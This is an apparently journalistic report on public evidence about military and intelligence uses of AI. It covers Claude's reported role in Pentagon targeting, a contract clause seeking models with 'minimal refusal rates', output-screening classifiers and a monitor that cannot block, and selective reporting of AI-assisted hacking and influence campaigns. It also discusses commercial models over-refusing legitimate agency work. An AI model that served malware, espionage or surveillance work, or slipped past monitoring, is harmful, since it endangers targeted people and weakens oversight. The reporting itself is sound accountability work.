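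The Intercept adds that none of the papers on Google and xAI contain an oversight section. This does not show that those companies have less oversight, because OpenAI's is the only contract for classified networks that the government has released. The reporters were still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States went to war with Iran while the Pentagon was supposed to be phasing out Claude. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's models in the bombardment, including for "target identification". Hegseth's ban allowed six months for the transition, though The Intercept describes the models as having been used despite the ban.

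Journalists have reported that Claude is part of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that delegates discussed at the UN's June meeting in Geneva. The contractor Palantir supplies Maven, which combines information from many sources and helps staff find and track targets. Armed forces call this work ISTAR, for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

"Target identification" could mean that Claude proposed places to bomb, or that it summarised reports on places analysts had already picked. The public record does not show which is correct, how often officers rejected the software's suggestions, or what the software's error rate was.

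A Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know. According to the court record, Anthropic cannot see what the military types into Claude, which is consistent with his answer. If he had no way to find out, Anthropic's silence about the strike is not selective.

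He could in principle have asked. But an unnamed Anthropic executive had once asked a defence contractor about the use of its technology in an operation, and the Pentagon counted this against the company in the memorandum that justified the designation. Amodei had already assured the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. A supplier that watched the episode would have learned that it could lose a customer by asking how its technology was used.

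OpenAI's position may be different. It says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. If so, its cleared staff could learn a good deal about how the military uses the system. The public record would still have the same gap, because secrecy rules would stop them from publishing what they learned.

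### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The papers that the Pentagon released include an updated contract with OpenAI, labelled P00003. It commits the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes what happened when reporters tried to find out whether OpenAI had signed the contract.

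The reporters had requested only final, executed contracts, and no page in the release is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. When the reporters asked, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the released text was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says that the text was an earlier draft, and that the department had proposed the wording but removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon official suggested that the text might be a draft, but could not explain why the department had released it. Some days later, the lawyer wrote that it "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but did not say when.

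The contract of 27 February has a section under the same heading about testing and refining mission models. The government redacted its entire text.

An outsider can safely conclude that the Pentagon wanted models that seldom refuse, because OpenAI's own defence is that the department asked for them. An outsider can also safely conclude that the later contract still deals with mission models in some way, but not whether the phrase survived. The redacted text could be a promise of minimal refusals, a softer version of that promise, or a list of test data.

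A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if OpenAI had signed a contract containing the phrase on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later. OpenAI's denial is broader, since its spokesman said it "has never agreed" to such language. OpenAI took a risk by saying this about a document that the government has promised to release, which counts somewhat in its favour. Against that, the request excluded drafts, and the government's lawyer at first stood by the release. But a clerk could have sent the wrong file, and the evidence doesn't justify calling either party a liar.

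Even a signed clause would not make clear what minimal refusal means. Khlaaf thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean that the model answers legitimate questions that a commercial version would refuse. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help adapt the service to the agency's work. Disease specialists need to ask about dangerous germs, and military analysts about bombs. A model could answer both and still refuse to pick out protesters for arrest. No list of the requests that the model should accept is public, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of model the Pentagon wanted.

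The signed text of P00003 and the redacted section would answer the question about the wording. Both parties have these documents, but OpenAI did not supply its copy either.

### Whether published safety tests apply

AI companies usually publish a system card, a report on how a model behaved in safety tests, with each major new model. They say much less publicly about versions for government customers. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it wrote that the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and refused less when handling classified material. It did not publish separate results. A year earlier, when it first described exceptions to its usage policy for government customers, it had mentioned foreign intelligence analysis and said that its ban on malicious cyber operations remained. The policy that Lin described had gone further by January 2026,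 unless the company does not consider government-authorised offensive operations malicious.

OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. In the same post, it says other companies have reduced their safeguards for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. This is a claim about competitors, but the court record partly supports it for Claude Gov.

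How far published results carry over depends on what the test measured. If a commercial model can find flaws in software, a government version built from it probably can too, and a tendency to invent facts is also likely to survive. Refusal rates are less likely to carry over, because the companies change that behaviour for these customers. An outsider can learn almost nothing about Claude Gov from tests of how well a company detects and blocks misuse, because Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything. A deployed Claude model also stays the same until the military replaces it, so the latest system card may describe a model that no soldier is using.

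According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not supervise this work. The court record describes how the tests work but does not include any scores. Legislators would want to see these results, and the Pentagon could publish at least a summary.

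### Lavender and the Gospel

The public has better numbers for two Israeli systems, Lavender and the Gospel, because people who had used them talked about them. Neither is a general-purpose model. Lavender was trained only to rate people, and the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

In November 2023, the Israeli army publicly praised the Gospel for producing targets quickly. The publications +972 and Local Call reported what the army had left out. For their April 2024 report on Lavender, they interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said that the software scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to a militant group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the software right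 in about 90 percent of cases. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure that the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, the software wrongly marked a tenth of the 37,000 people, or 3,700. No such figure is available for Claude in Iran. The 3,700 estimate is far from certain because the officers were anonymous, people troubled by what they did may be more willing to talk, and no outsider has seen the sample. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Still, six insiders gave broadly matching accounts, and the army's reply confirmed that the system existed.

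Lavender's error rate also does not transfer to a language model. Lavender compared personal data with the data of known militants, so it wrongly flagged people with similar habits, such as police officers and militants' relatives. A language model that summarises intelligence might instead misread a sentence or make up a source. Readers can easily mistake Lavender's 10 percent for an estimate of Maven's error rate when no other figure is available.

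### The case for secrecy and its limits

The government's best argument for secrecy is that an enemy could use what it learned. If the Pentagon published a test in which its targeting software mistook a certain kind of decoy for a missile launcher, the other side would start building those decoys. The danger is greater with general-purpose models, because an adversary who knows which model the military runs may be able to rent a closely related one and practise attacks on it. Information about when a model refuses is sensitive for the same reason. If a model stops work whenever a document contains instructions for making nerve gas, an enemy could plant such instructions in files it expects American analysts to feed into the system.

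Analysts' methods also need protection, because a log of their prompts would show what they were looking for and what they did not yet know. During a war, courts give such concerns great weight. When the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

These reasons for secrecy apply to weaknesses, prompts and operations, but much less to the rules that the military has agreed to follow. An enemy gains little from learning how a contract defines surveillance of Americans, or who has the power to suspend the system when it fails. Whether to publish an error rate is harder to decide. An average over many tasks would help an enemy much less than a list of the failures, but it might still reveal how far commanders can rely on the software.

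There is good evidence that officials classify more than they need to. In 2004 Carol Haave, then a deputy under secretary of defense, told a congressional hearing that officials overclassified information in about half of their classification decisions. A federal panel that hears appeals against refusals to declassify has released at least part of the disputed material in most of its cases since 1996. Erwin Griswold argued for the government in 1971 that newspapers should not print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication.

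None of this evidence concerns AI, and each piece has a weakness. Haave gave a rough judgement, not a count. The appeals are not a representative sample, because people tend to appeal when they expect to win. Griswold was writing about history, which is less useful to an enemy than details of a working system. The combined evidence makes it likely that some redactions in the AI contracts protect nothing important, but it doesn't show which ones.

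In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot that uses AI to manage classification. The idea has some promise because most classification decisions copy a label from an earlier document, and software could check more thoroughly than a tired official whether the new document still contains the secret passage. But much would depend on the training data, since a model trained on past decisions would learn to overclassify, and would do it faster than people do. To judge the pilot, outsiders would need to know how often independent reviewers found that the software had classified too much or too little, and the department would have to decide whether to classify that figure.

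### What lawsuits can recover

The public learned the wording of the 2025 contracts through the Freedom of Information Act, after no company or official had volunteered it. The process was slow, and the contracts were more than halfway through their two-year term when the reporting appeared. The Intercept had help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, but most requesters have no such support. The government also chose what to black out, and although requesters can challenge redactions in court, judges rarely overrule officials on national security. The reporters knew what to ask for because the Pentagon had announced the contracts and the quarrel with Anthropic had drawn attention to them.

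In Anthropic's lawsuit, each side had a reason to submit documents that the other would have preferred to keep private, including three months of e-mails between Amodei and an under secretary. Because the parties chose their documents to win, the record contains a lot about whether Anthropic could be trusted but almost nothing about whether Claude worked well in combat.

Such a record exists only where a supplier and the government are in dispute. Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the public knows far less about their models on classified networks than about Claude. A ranking of the four companies by published evidence of involvement in war would probably put Anthropic first, although it is the company the Pentagon has been trying to remove.

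## Offensive cyber: whose attacks get reported

Offensive cyber operations are intrusions into, or disruption of, someone else's computer systems. Hackers hide these operations, so most public knowledge of them comes from threat reports by the companies that detect them. Researchers measured the bias in such reports before hackers could use language models. AI companies now publish threat reports too, which cover different victims from the older reports, though the attackers they name differ much less.

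### What security firms left out before AI

The best measurement comes from *A tale of two cybers* by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), who collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018. Commercial security firms wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres, such as the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, wrote the other 71.

Their theory starts from how the firms make money. A security firm sells private intelligence and protection, and gives its public reports away as advertising. One researcher, then at the security firm Kaspersky, called the purpose of such reports a "PR-coup". An attack makes good advertising if it uses unusual methods, hits a rich or famous victim, or comes from a notorious attacker. Civil society groups, such as human-rights campaigners and exile communities, cannot pay for expensive protection, and attackers can often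 break into their poorly defended systems by cheap and ordinary means. Maschmeyer and his co-authors therefore tested three hypotheses:

- Firms underreport threats to civil society.
- Their reports concentrate on victims in the richer countries of the Global North.
- They concentrate on attackers that their mostly North American audience sees as adversaries, namely Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

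The results fit all three. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (4 percent) made it their main focus. Eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for breaking into phones and computers, although the Citizen Lab had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018. Apart from three operations in Egypt, the firms reported no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America. The independent centres reported twelve in five African countries and six in four Latin American ones.

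The two groups differ just as much in which governments they blame. The firms traced 40 campaigns against civil society to a state, 35 of them to China (18), Russia (11) or Iran (6) and the other five to Vietnam, North Korea and Lebanon. The independent centres traced six campaigns to China, Russia and Iran and eleven to other governments: three each to Ethiopia and Mexico, and one each to Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. China, Russia and Iran therefore account for 88 percent of the campaigns the firms traced to a state, but 35 percent of those the centres did. If both groups had drawn at random from one pool of campaigns, a gap that wide would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

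Neither the firms nor the independent centres chose attacks at random. Maschmeyer and colleagues call their comparison a "hoop test", which a theory must pass to survive but can pass and still be wrong, because rival theories might pass it too. If the firms and the centres had blamed the same states in the same proportions, the researchers would have had to give up the idea that firms favour stories about their customers' adversaries. The gap they found is consistent with that idea, but they acknowledge that it could also have arisen because independent centres look for attacks on civil society. They add that the centres' reports are no more representative than the firms'.

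Nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks hits civil society, so 13 percent cannot be called too low without an outside benchmark. The comparison also calls for caution because it makes the Citizen Lab's work look good, and Deibert directs the Citizen Lab.

Four of the eleven campaigns that only the independent centres reported belonged to Gulf monarchies that work closely with the US military, so the firms missed operations by American partners. But neither group traced any campaign against civil society to the United States itself. The study tallied attackers only for campaigns against civil society, so it doesn't show how often American agencies break into foreign ministries or telephone networks.

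### Whether the firms knew

By definition, an omission is selective silence only if the author knew about what they left out. Counts like these cannot establish that, though the three case studies in the same paper come closer to doing so.

APT28 is a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Security firms wrote 57 reports on it, of which 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. Yet FireEye had noted in 2014, in the first commercial report on the group, that it went after journalists. SecureWorks later found that 36 percent of the targets in one APT28 campaign belonged to civil society, second only to the military at 41 percent. For this group, at least, the reporting can be compared with data on who was targeted. An analyst who read only the commercial reports would have thought that APT28 attacked civil society occasionally, although it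 was one of the group's main targets.

In another case, a group called Tropic Trooper had attacked Tibetan activists, but none of the five commercial reports on the group mentions civil society. PwC's report cites Citizen Lab research on the group but doesn't mention the activists it had targeted. Trend Micro's report lists a web address containing the words "tibetnews" among the technical traces, without comment. The researchers admit that this is not conclusive. A busy analyst can paste in a list of addresses without reading it. Still, both firms had evidence of the Tibetan victims and so could have known about them, which a count of reports alone can't establish.

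The third attacker, an unknown group that spent perhaps $1,000 on a campaign against Tibetans, appeared in no commercial report until it became more skilled. Six months after the Citizen Lab exposed the group, the firm Recorded Future published a thorough study of its new, more sophisticated campaign. Commercial firms probably left out the earlier campaign more from lack of interest than from a wish to withhold what they knew.

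Even famous attacks can have forgotten victims. Maschmeyer (2018), in *Eliminating a Blind Spot*, gives the example of the 2009 Aurora campaign, which became notorious because the attackers stole source code from Google. Few people remember that its other main target was the Tibetan community.

Security companies supplied most of the public evidence on Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear site and that journalists later attributed to the United States and Israel. This is evidence against the idea that Western firms protect Western governments, but it is what the commercial theory predicts. Stuxnet was the most technically remarkable malware anyone had seen, so a firm could show off its engineers by analyzing it. A firm that writes reports to win customers has a reason to report on a spectacular allied operation, but little reason to report on a dull one. Even when it does publish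 a report, it may not name the state responsible.

### How an AI company's threat report comes about

A security firm usually starts from the victim's computer and works back towards the attacker, while an AI company starts from the attacker's account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) calls this a "unique vantage point", because the same user may ask a chatbot both to repair code and to write a fake news article. E-mail providers and social networks would each see only one of these activities.

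An investigation begins when detection software or a tip from another company flags an account. Investigators look for other accounts that behave the same way, compare them with what outsiders have published, and try to work out who is behind them. They ban the accounts and share their findings with other companies and sometimes the authorities. Someone then chooses which cases to publish.

Investigators can see only what happens on their company's own service. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI writes that it cannot independently verify what a group of Russian-speaking criminals did elsewhere with the code it had obtained. OpenAI also describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or fixing a program, that could be innocent or part of an attack. It therefore judges patterns of behaviour over time, which helps against clumsy or persistent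 users. A disciplined intelligence agency that asks only ordinary questions would be harder to notice, whichever country it worked for.

Attribution is mostly inference. In the October edition, OpenAI describes a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean and were active at hours that fit the Korean peninsula's time zone. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomats described by the security firm Trellix. OpenAI called this consistent with what specialists believe about North Korean hackers but declined to attribute the activity to them. For another cluster, it relied on the use of Chinese, targets such as Taiwan's chip industry, and overlaps with research by two other security firms.

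This dependence on earlier reports can skew any count of attackers, because investigators recognise a group more easily if someone has already described its habits. If security firms have spent fifteen years describing Chinese, Russian and Iranian groups and have seldom written about Mexican or Emirati ones, AI companies will find it easier to identify groups from the first three countries. Their counts could then repeat the security firms' skew even if the companies add none of their own.

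AI may make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a single hacktivist and a state espionage group running campaigns of similar sophistication. Anthropic concludes that skill no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Without that clue, investigators will presumably rely more on language, targets and old reports.

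Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. The company holds a larger body of data. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts and found that 67.3 percent had used AI to write malware. A few striking cases from such a pool may teach defenders a great deal, but nobody can use them to estimate each country's share of attacks.

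OpenAI's February 2025 report openly presents its work as support for "U.S. and allied governments" against adversaries and other malicious actors. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes part of the company's mission as disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". OpenAI's usage rules are broader and also forbid unauthorised surveillance on behalf of any government. The statements of purpose do not quite set a limit on what OpenAI will report, because it does not say that it would leave an allied agency's break-in unpublished, and readers cannot tell whether it has ever found one.

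### The states named in 2025 and 2026

The count below covers five reports by OpenAI and three by Anthropic. It includes a state if the company linked that state's government, or hackers working for it, to breaking into computers or building tools to do so, whichever chapter the case appears in. It excludes operators whom the company identified only by their language, as well as job fraud, covert persuasion campaigns and the monitoring of public posts. It also excludes threat reports from Google and Microsoft, and a report that Anthropic published in March 2025.

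The count also includes OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The entry for Anthropic's August 2025 report is based on a news summary, The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025).

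| Report | State linked to hacking | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | North Korea | "Potentially associated" |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | China | Groups that others had publicly attributed to China |
| Anthropic, August 2025 (from The Day After AI) | China | A "Chinese-linked" group |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | China | Language and targets consistent with Chinese intelligence needs |
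| Anthropic, November 2025 | China | A state-sponsored group |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | None | No case listed as a cyber operation |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | None | Persuasion campaigns only |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russia, Iran | Russia: consistent with public reporting on a known group. Iran: high confidence for two units |

China appears in four of the eight reports, and Russia, Iran and North Korea in one each. The United States and its close allies appear in none. This pattern goes back to the beginning of such reports. In early 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft named two groups from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. Maschmeyer and his co-authors had picked the same four countries in advance as the adversaries a North American audience would expect to read about.

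The table's details depend on the counting rule, but no reasonable rule would add an American agency. Counting by language would add Russian speakers in both of OpenAI's later 2025 reports and Korean speakers in the October one. Counting by chapter heading would drop Iran, because Anthropic put its Iranian malware cases in the surveillance chapter.

The attackers' language is a particularly bad basis for classifying one espionage operation in Anthropic's 2026 report. The operators spoke Chinese, probably live in Changsha, and scouted government networks in several regions, which sounds like the work of a state. But two of them were undergraduates, Anthropic does not tie the group to any government, and the break-ins they carried out by hand hit only victims inside China. Someone who skims the report for evidence of Chinese attacks on the West could easily count this operation by mistake.

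The case that comes closest to involving an ally is in the surveillance chapter of the same report. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connects to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which it describes as apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor. The user was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, probably for customers in the Gulf. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no sign that the vendor had gone on to break into anyone's phone, but it still named the company. The two AI companies evidently do not shield every American partner, since their chapters on persuasion campaigns also name actors in countries friendly to the United States, including a marketing firm in the Philippines that promoted the country's president.

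The AI companies also cover neglected victims better than the old security firms did. Anthropic's surveillance chapter contains ten cases, and most of the targets are people whom commercial reports used to skip: Tibetans, Uyghurs, Hong Kong democrats, Iranian exiles, and ordinary petitioners in Chinese cities. An AI company has less reason to favor rich victims, because it finds attackers through its own service and does not mainly sell protection to the people under attack. But four of the ten cases come from China and four from Iran, and the other two concern Mali and the S2T account. The reporting is still about as skewed by attacker as it was in 2018, even though the skew by victim has mostly gone.

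### Innocent reasons for a skewed count

Rival states may simply run more AI-assisted operations. China, Russia and Iran have large hacking programmes, and even the independent centres traced about a third of the campaigns they covered to these three states. Their operators may also rely on American chatbots more than allied agencies do, either because they need help writing convincing English or because their contractors buy whatever works. Neither possibility can be checked, because there is no outside count of AI-assisted operations.

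A better documented explanation is that American agencies use services that Anthropic does not police in the same way as its others. By January 2026, an agency could have used Claude Gov to break into a foreign network without violating Anthropic's rules, and the company's investigators would not have seen it. Threat reports cover users who are caught breaking the rules, so they would not have included this operation.

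Which attacks get reported depends partly on how "misuse" is defined. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) defines it as use that a technology's creators "did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful". This definition is sensible for engineers who want to prevent surprises, but it means that an intrusion by a Russian intelligence service counts as misuse, while the same intrusion by a customer counts as ordinary work if the supplier has agreed to it.

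Access rules add to the bias. OpenAI does not offer its models in China or North Korea, so a user there breaks its rules just by logging in. In its October 2025 report, the company objected to accounts linked to Chinese government entities partly because they violated its policies on national security uses. It has since signed an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. A company may have good reasons to sell to one army and not another, but its list of violators will then reflect its choice of customers as well as what the armies do.

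Some users leave a company's platform before anyone can count them. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some actors had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards obstructed them. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a national interception system for the state intelligence service, which then ran it on its own machines with other models, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but not the system. A rich and technically able agency could do the design work without Claude and never open an account. This may well describe America's allies, but not only them. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Chinese planning for covert online operations also emphasises models that run locally.

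Finally, naming a government as the attacker is risky. A firm loses credibility if it names the wrong one and may face retaliation if it names the right one. Commercial reports in the 2009–2018 collection linked attacks to a state only about half the time. Naming its own government is an obvious risk for an American AI company after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over a contract dispute.

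This last explanation is only partly innocent. An investigator who cannot tell which service is behind an account has nothing to withhold, but one who can tell may keep quiet to protect the employer's contracts. Outsiders cannot distinguish the two cases, because the public literature has the same gap either way.

Licensed access seems the strongest of these explanations, because documents support it and it would hide American operations completely. But it applies only to approved customers on special services, and many of the people who hack for friendly governments are police contractors, spyware vendors and freelancers with ordinary accounts. The S2T case shows that such users exist, and the independent centres' eleven extra campaigns suggest that their customers hack. One would expect a few of them to appear in the hacking chapters by now, but eight reports are too few to conclude much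 from their absence.

### Data that could settle it

The companies already have the most useful figures, which are, for each country, how many hacking groups they examined and how many of those cases they published. Suppose a company examined 30 groups working for rival states and published nine of those cases, and examined ten working for allies and published none. If allied cases also had a 30 percent chance of publication, the company would publish none of the ten only about 3 percent of the time. Publishing none would therefore be good evidence that the company was leaving out allied cases, but not of why, because those cases might be less interesting or harder to prove.

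If the company had instead examined no allied groups, its editors would have had none to drop. The gap would arise earlier, from what the detection software looks for, which tips come in, and whether staff can see government accounts. A company could address this without publishing secrets by releasing totals for broad groups of countries and leaving out every name. Anthropic worked out percentages for 832 accounts by type of activity, so it could presumably do the same by region, with a large category for "unknown".

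It would also help if companies disclosed their internal rules on whether an investigator can open a case on a paying government customer and who has to approve publication. A company might have to make the awkward admission that it never investigates certain customers, but readers would then know about the gap instead of having to guess, and could interpret the count accordingly.

Outsiders can study attacks by starting from the victims, as the Citizen Lab did with spyware. In 2018 its researchers found that an operator linked to the Saudi government had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a student in Canada who ran a satirical video channel. He was not an obviously important victim, and the researchers found him only because they were tracking the spyware vendor's customers across many countries. This approach is harder with AI-assisted attacks. Investigators can match malware on a phone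 to its seller, but code that a chatbot helped write may look like any other code. Unless the attacker is careless, the victim's machine will show that a break-in happened but not whether AI was involved.

Reports by Chinese or Russian security firms offer another check on American reports, because those firms' customers fear different attackers. The firms also have reason to please their own governments, so their reports are probably skewed in the opposite direction. But a Chinese report can still reveal an American operation that American reports omit, if it includes technical evidence that a third party can test.

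### What is public about governments' own use

The evidence on AI-assisted hacking by governments is uneven in detail as well as in which governments it names. Anthropic devotes several pages to the Russian espionage group. It identifies more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and reports that the hackers wanted drone technology and diplomatic mail. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing which systems to examine to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while people mainly adjusted the instructions. Anthropic also says that in the operations it studied, humans kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack.

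A defender can put this straight into a threat model, because it identifies the actor, the purpose and the victims, and gives some idea of how much faster the work now goes. Estimates of how much AI adds still vary. In 2025 OpenAI repeatedly found that its models had given hackers no capability they could not have got elsewhere, whereas Anthropic wrote in 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals. Both claims rest on evidence from real operations, and both may be right, since the models had improved in between and the companies were looking at different users.

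Documents that came out of the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies show that US agencies had permission to hack with Claude Gov, but do not describe any break-ins. They also do not establish whether American hackers use language models for anything beyond routine tasks such as summarising manuals. A reader who wanted to add the United States to a threat model would know that its agencies had permission to hack, but not the victims, methods or frequency of any attacks.

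No one seems likely to supply them. The victim of such an operation might find the intrusion but would not see the prompts. Anthropic could not see them either, and secrecy rules would bind any OpenAI staff who could. The agency would know everything but could classify it. With the Russian group, by contrast, the company that supplied the model could read what the hackers typed and had strong reasons to publish it.

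## Influence operations: whose campaigns get reported

An influence operation is a covert, organised attempt to shape opinion under false identities or hidden sponsorship. Unlike a hacking intrusion, which can go undetected for years, an influence operation has to post in public, but outsiders struggle to find out who wrote the posts. Social media companies hold the log-in, device and payment records that could show who did, and they choose how much to release.

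### From detection to disclosure

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes networks of accounts that work together under false identities. Its rule applies regardless of what the posts say or whether the operators are foreign or domestic, so a Pentagon account with a false name breaks it just as a Russian one does. AI companies start from the accounts used to generate the text, as they do with hacking. In one Chinese case, OpenAI learned how the operators planned to avoid detection on Facebook because they had asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

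Once investigators have found a network, the company has to decide whether to remove the accounts or warn the operators privately, whether to announce a removal and name a sponsor, and how much data to give outside researchers. Any of these decisions can keep a campaign by its own government or an ally out of the public record. For example, officials can ask the company to wait, or its lawyers may want stronger proof before it accuses its own country's army.

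Western networks do appear in Meta's list of its disclosures since 2017, which includes removals from the United States, Britain, France, Spain and Israel. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) traces the networks the company has removed to 81 countries, led by Russia with 53 networks, Iran with 41 and China with 14. These counts go by place of origin, which is not always the sponsor's country. One recent network operated from France and Spain and promoted Russian military cooperation in West Africa. Meta thinks freelancers ran it for Russian clients, so a count of Western campaigns by origin would wrongly include it.

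### The Pentagon's fake accounts

In July and August 2022, Twitter (now X) and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. The companies gave part of the data to Graphika, a firm that maps social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, which published their findings as *Unheard Voice* (2022). The operators set up sham news outlets and invented people with computer-generated faces. Some of their posts criticized Russia for invading Ukraine.

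Neither Twitter nor Meta named the operator or shared the technical details of its investigation. Twitter gave the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, and Meta gave only the United States. Readers could not tell whether the sponsor was an agency, a contractor or a group of enthusiasts. In November 2022 Meta added that the campaign had links to people associated with the US military.

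Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory called this the most extensive covert pro-Western operation on social media that open-source researchers had yet analysed. They added that, with few exceptions, research in their field had focused on authoritarian regimes. They gave no count of studies, but they had little reason to exaggerate a blind spot in their own field.

The public learned of a worse campaign from journalists. In June 2024, Reuters reported in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* that the US military had used fake accounts in the Philippines and elsewhere from 2020 to mid-2021 to spread distrust of China's Covid vaccine, masks and test kits. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer told Reuters.

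According to Reuters, Facebook employees had easily identified the military's fake accounts by the summer of 2020, and executives complained privately to the Pentagon. The military replied that it used many of the accounts against terrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. Some stayed active. Reuters bases this account on unnamed former officials and others familiar with the talks. If this is right, Facebook's silence was selective in the full sense, because it knew about American military accounts two years before it announced removing any.

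The request had some justification, since taking down an account that officers use to watch extremist recruiters could ruin years of work or put an informant at risk. But that reasoning does not apply to accounts used to tell Filipinos during a pandemic that a vaccine was fake.

### AI-assisted campaigns by democracies and their contractors

The people running the 2022 accounts used AI only for details such as profile pictures, but US Special Operations Command wants to do much more with it. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) quotes a wish list for the next five to seven years, in which the command asks for teams of AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations" and "suppress dissenting arguments". The command also wants software that looks up people who try to discredit its messages and uses what it finds to target them individually. A spokesman confirmed the interest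 in AI and said that people would oversee the tools and that the operations do not target Americans. The wish list is not evidence that the command has bought or used any of these tools.

William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, which does much research for the Pentagon, defends such tools. He told The Intercept that China and Russia already run AI campaigns at scale and that countering them probably requires AI at the same scale. Public warnings about AI propaganda usually treat the United States as a target. The Intercept cites the example of a 2023 report by Freedom House, a non-profit that received State Department funds. Freedom House discussed possible use by China and Russia but mentioned American use only briefly, in connection with election campaigns. This is an omission by actor, although the wish list was not yet public when the report was written.

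The clearest case of an AI-assisted campaign that outsiders tie to a democracy's government was aimed at Iran. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. A team at Clemson University found the first 37 because they posted at the same hours, from the same version of X's software, with identical strings of hashtags. On 23 June 2025, while Israeli aircraft were bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, one account posted an AI-generated video of the explosion. Several news outlets republished it as real.

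The researchers think that an Israeli agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network, and they give American involvement a medium-high likelihood. They rely heavily on timing, since the video appeared at 12:05, before the raid ended at 12:18. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the first bombs fell at about 11:17 and, as the researchers acknowledge, a team with an AI video tool might have had time to make a short clip. Other clues also point to Israel, including posting hours that fit a working day in the region and an apparently coordinated account that openly promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians. X could check the registration data, which outsiders cannot see. Fittarelli and colleagues sent the company a list of the accounts but had received no reply when they published two weeks later.

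Campaigns from allied countries are easier to expose when they target another state with its own investigators. In March 2026 Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, disclosed a scheme against a French party and its candidates in local elections. The press then reported that the authorities suspected an Israeli firm, at first without naming it, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Reuters identified the firm as BlackCore in May. Viginum also named it in June and said it was suspected of operating in New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo as well, according to L'Orient Today.

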